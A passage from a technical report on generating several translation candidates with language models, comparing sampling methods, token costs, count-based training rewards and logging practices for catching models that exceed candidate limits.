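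The 2023 result is best read as a finding about one early model, because newer models don't all show the same weakness. In the 54-language test, the first of several candidates scored slightly worse than a single translation for both Gemma models, but slightly better for both Qwen models and for OLMo-32B. The sets of segments differ a little because the researchers removed overlong candidates.

Troshin and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing five Qwen3 models on school maths problems. The table gives the range across the models. Wording diversity is the share of word sequences in a set that are distinct, and method diversity is the share of calculation steps that are distinct.

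| Method | Solutions found | Accuracy | Wording diversity | Method diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.2–5.0 | 89–94% | 33–48% | 31–48% |
| List in one reply | 2.3–3.9 | 73–92% | 66–73% | 56–65% |
| One at a time, earlier ones shown | 4.2–5.0 | 73–91% | 60–70% | 56–80% |

Both methods that let the model see its earlier answers gave much more varied sets than independent sampling. The comparison favors the list, because a smaller set is less likely to contain repeats, but the one-at-a-time method produced nearly five solutions and was still far more varied than independent sampling. Accuracy changed little except in two cases. The list lowered one model's accuracy from 89% to 73%, and the one-at-a-time method lowered another's from 94% to 73%.

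Variety suits maths because different routes can reach the same correct answer, but in translation a candidate can differ from the others because it is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that independent samples kept the meaning of the source only at low temperatures. The best of ten samples beat the greedy translation, but a system would need a way to identify it. The worst of the ten had the most influence on how systems ranked, so the quality of the weakest candidate matters when an application shows users all of them.

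Independent samples also tend to resemble each other. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that ten regenerated answers often express one idea in slightly different words. It proposes choosing the whole set at once, using a probability model that favors sets of answers that are individually good and different from each other. The caller fixes the size of the set, so the number of candidates is known in advance. The method improved results on open-ended writing and ambiguous database questions, but the paper's tests don't establish how well it would work for translation.

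A simpler approach is to tell each independent call that its answer should stand out from other possible answers to the same task. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), this made ideas more diverse for all three models tested and used only about 1.1 times as many tokens. The instruction is riskier for translation, because an odd or inaccurate rendering also stands out.

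Cost depends mainly on how much the model writes before each candidate. Farinhas and colleagues paid for the prompt once and then for each sample. If the output is a share *s* of the tokens in a single call, *n* samples cost 1 + (*n* − 1)*s* times as much as one. Their English–German figures fit *s* ≈ 0.375, so five samples cost about 2.5 times as much as one, 20 cost about 8 times as much and 50 about 19 times.

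Reasoning text changes the comparison. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the reasoning 2,000 and each translation 100. Five independent samples take 1,000 + 5 × 2,100 = 11,500 tokens if the prompt counts once. A list takes 1,000 + 2,000 + 500 = 3,500 because the model reasons only once. Asking for one translation at a time takes 16,500 because each call reads the prompt and the earlier candidates again. For a reasoning model, a list that stops at five therefore uses the fewest tokens, but independent samples may finish sooner because they can run in parallel.

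### A reward for the correct count

One option is to train the model with a reward for keeping to the limit. A program can easily check the count, but training is expensive and requires access to the model's weights or a provider's training service.

No published study appears to have trained a translation model on this reward. Javorský and colleagues cite a related 2024 case in which a reward based on the number of speech sounds controlled the length of Hindi translations. Olmo 3's training already rewarded keeping to other number limits, but OLMo-32B still wrote too many candidates, so the reward would have to cover translations specifically. The prompts should also vary the limit, because otherwise a model could earn the full reward by always writing three candidates.

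A reward based only on count allows bad translations, since two copies of a poor sentence satisfy a range of two to five. Adding a quality score fixes this but also affects how many candidates the model writes. Averaging the score over all candidates rewards the model for stopping at two whenever a third would lower the average, while scoring only the best candidate rewards it for always writing five. A developer should decide which behavior they want before choosing how to score quality.

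### What truncation hides, and what to log

Keeping only the first five candidates in each completion makes a model that ignored the limit look as if it obeyed. With this cut, OLMo-32B would have had at most 259,200 candidates instead of 850,527. The two invented models from the section on counting, which both averaged ten candidates, would average 3.2 and 5.0.

The overrun is known only because Marmonier and colleagues kept the full totals. Their main tables stop at the fifth position, where OLMo-32B has five scores like every other model, and its mean of 16.41 candidates appears only in an appendix. Someone who had only the cleaned data might choose OLMo-32B for a live service without a stopping rule, and discover the surplus only after being billed for it.

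*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured output from small models, offers a good pattern for logging. Each record keeps the prompt, the schema, the software that ran the model, the raw output, the result of extraction, the time taken and the number of output tokens. For translation candidates, a log should also include:

- the count limit and the sampling settings
- the number of candidates in the answer before any cut, and the number kept
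- the number of exact duplicates
- whether the reply ended with the end token, a stopping rule or the token cap

The raw output is small enough to keep. Even if all 51,840 of a model's replies had reached the 16,000-token cap, the text would take up only a few gigabytes.

If a stopping rule always ends the request at the fifth closing tag, logs can't show whether the model would have stopped there anyway. Ending the request at the sixth opening tag solves this, because a reply that gets that far has broken the limit. The model only has to generate one extra assessment. Another option is to run a small random sample of requests without the rule and count the candidates returned.
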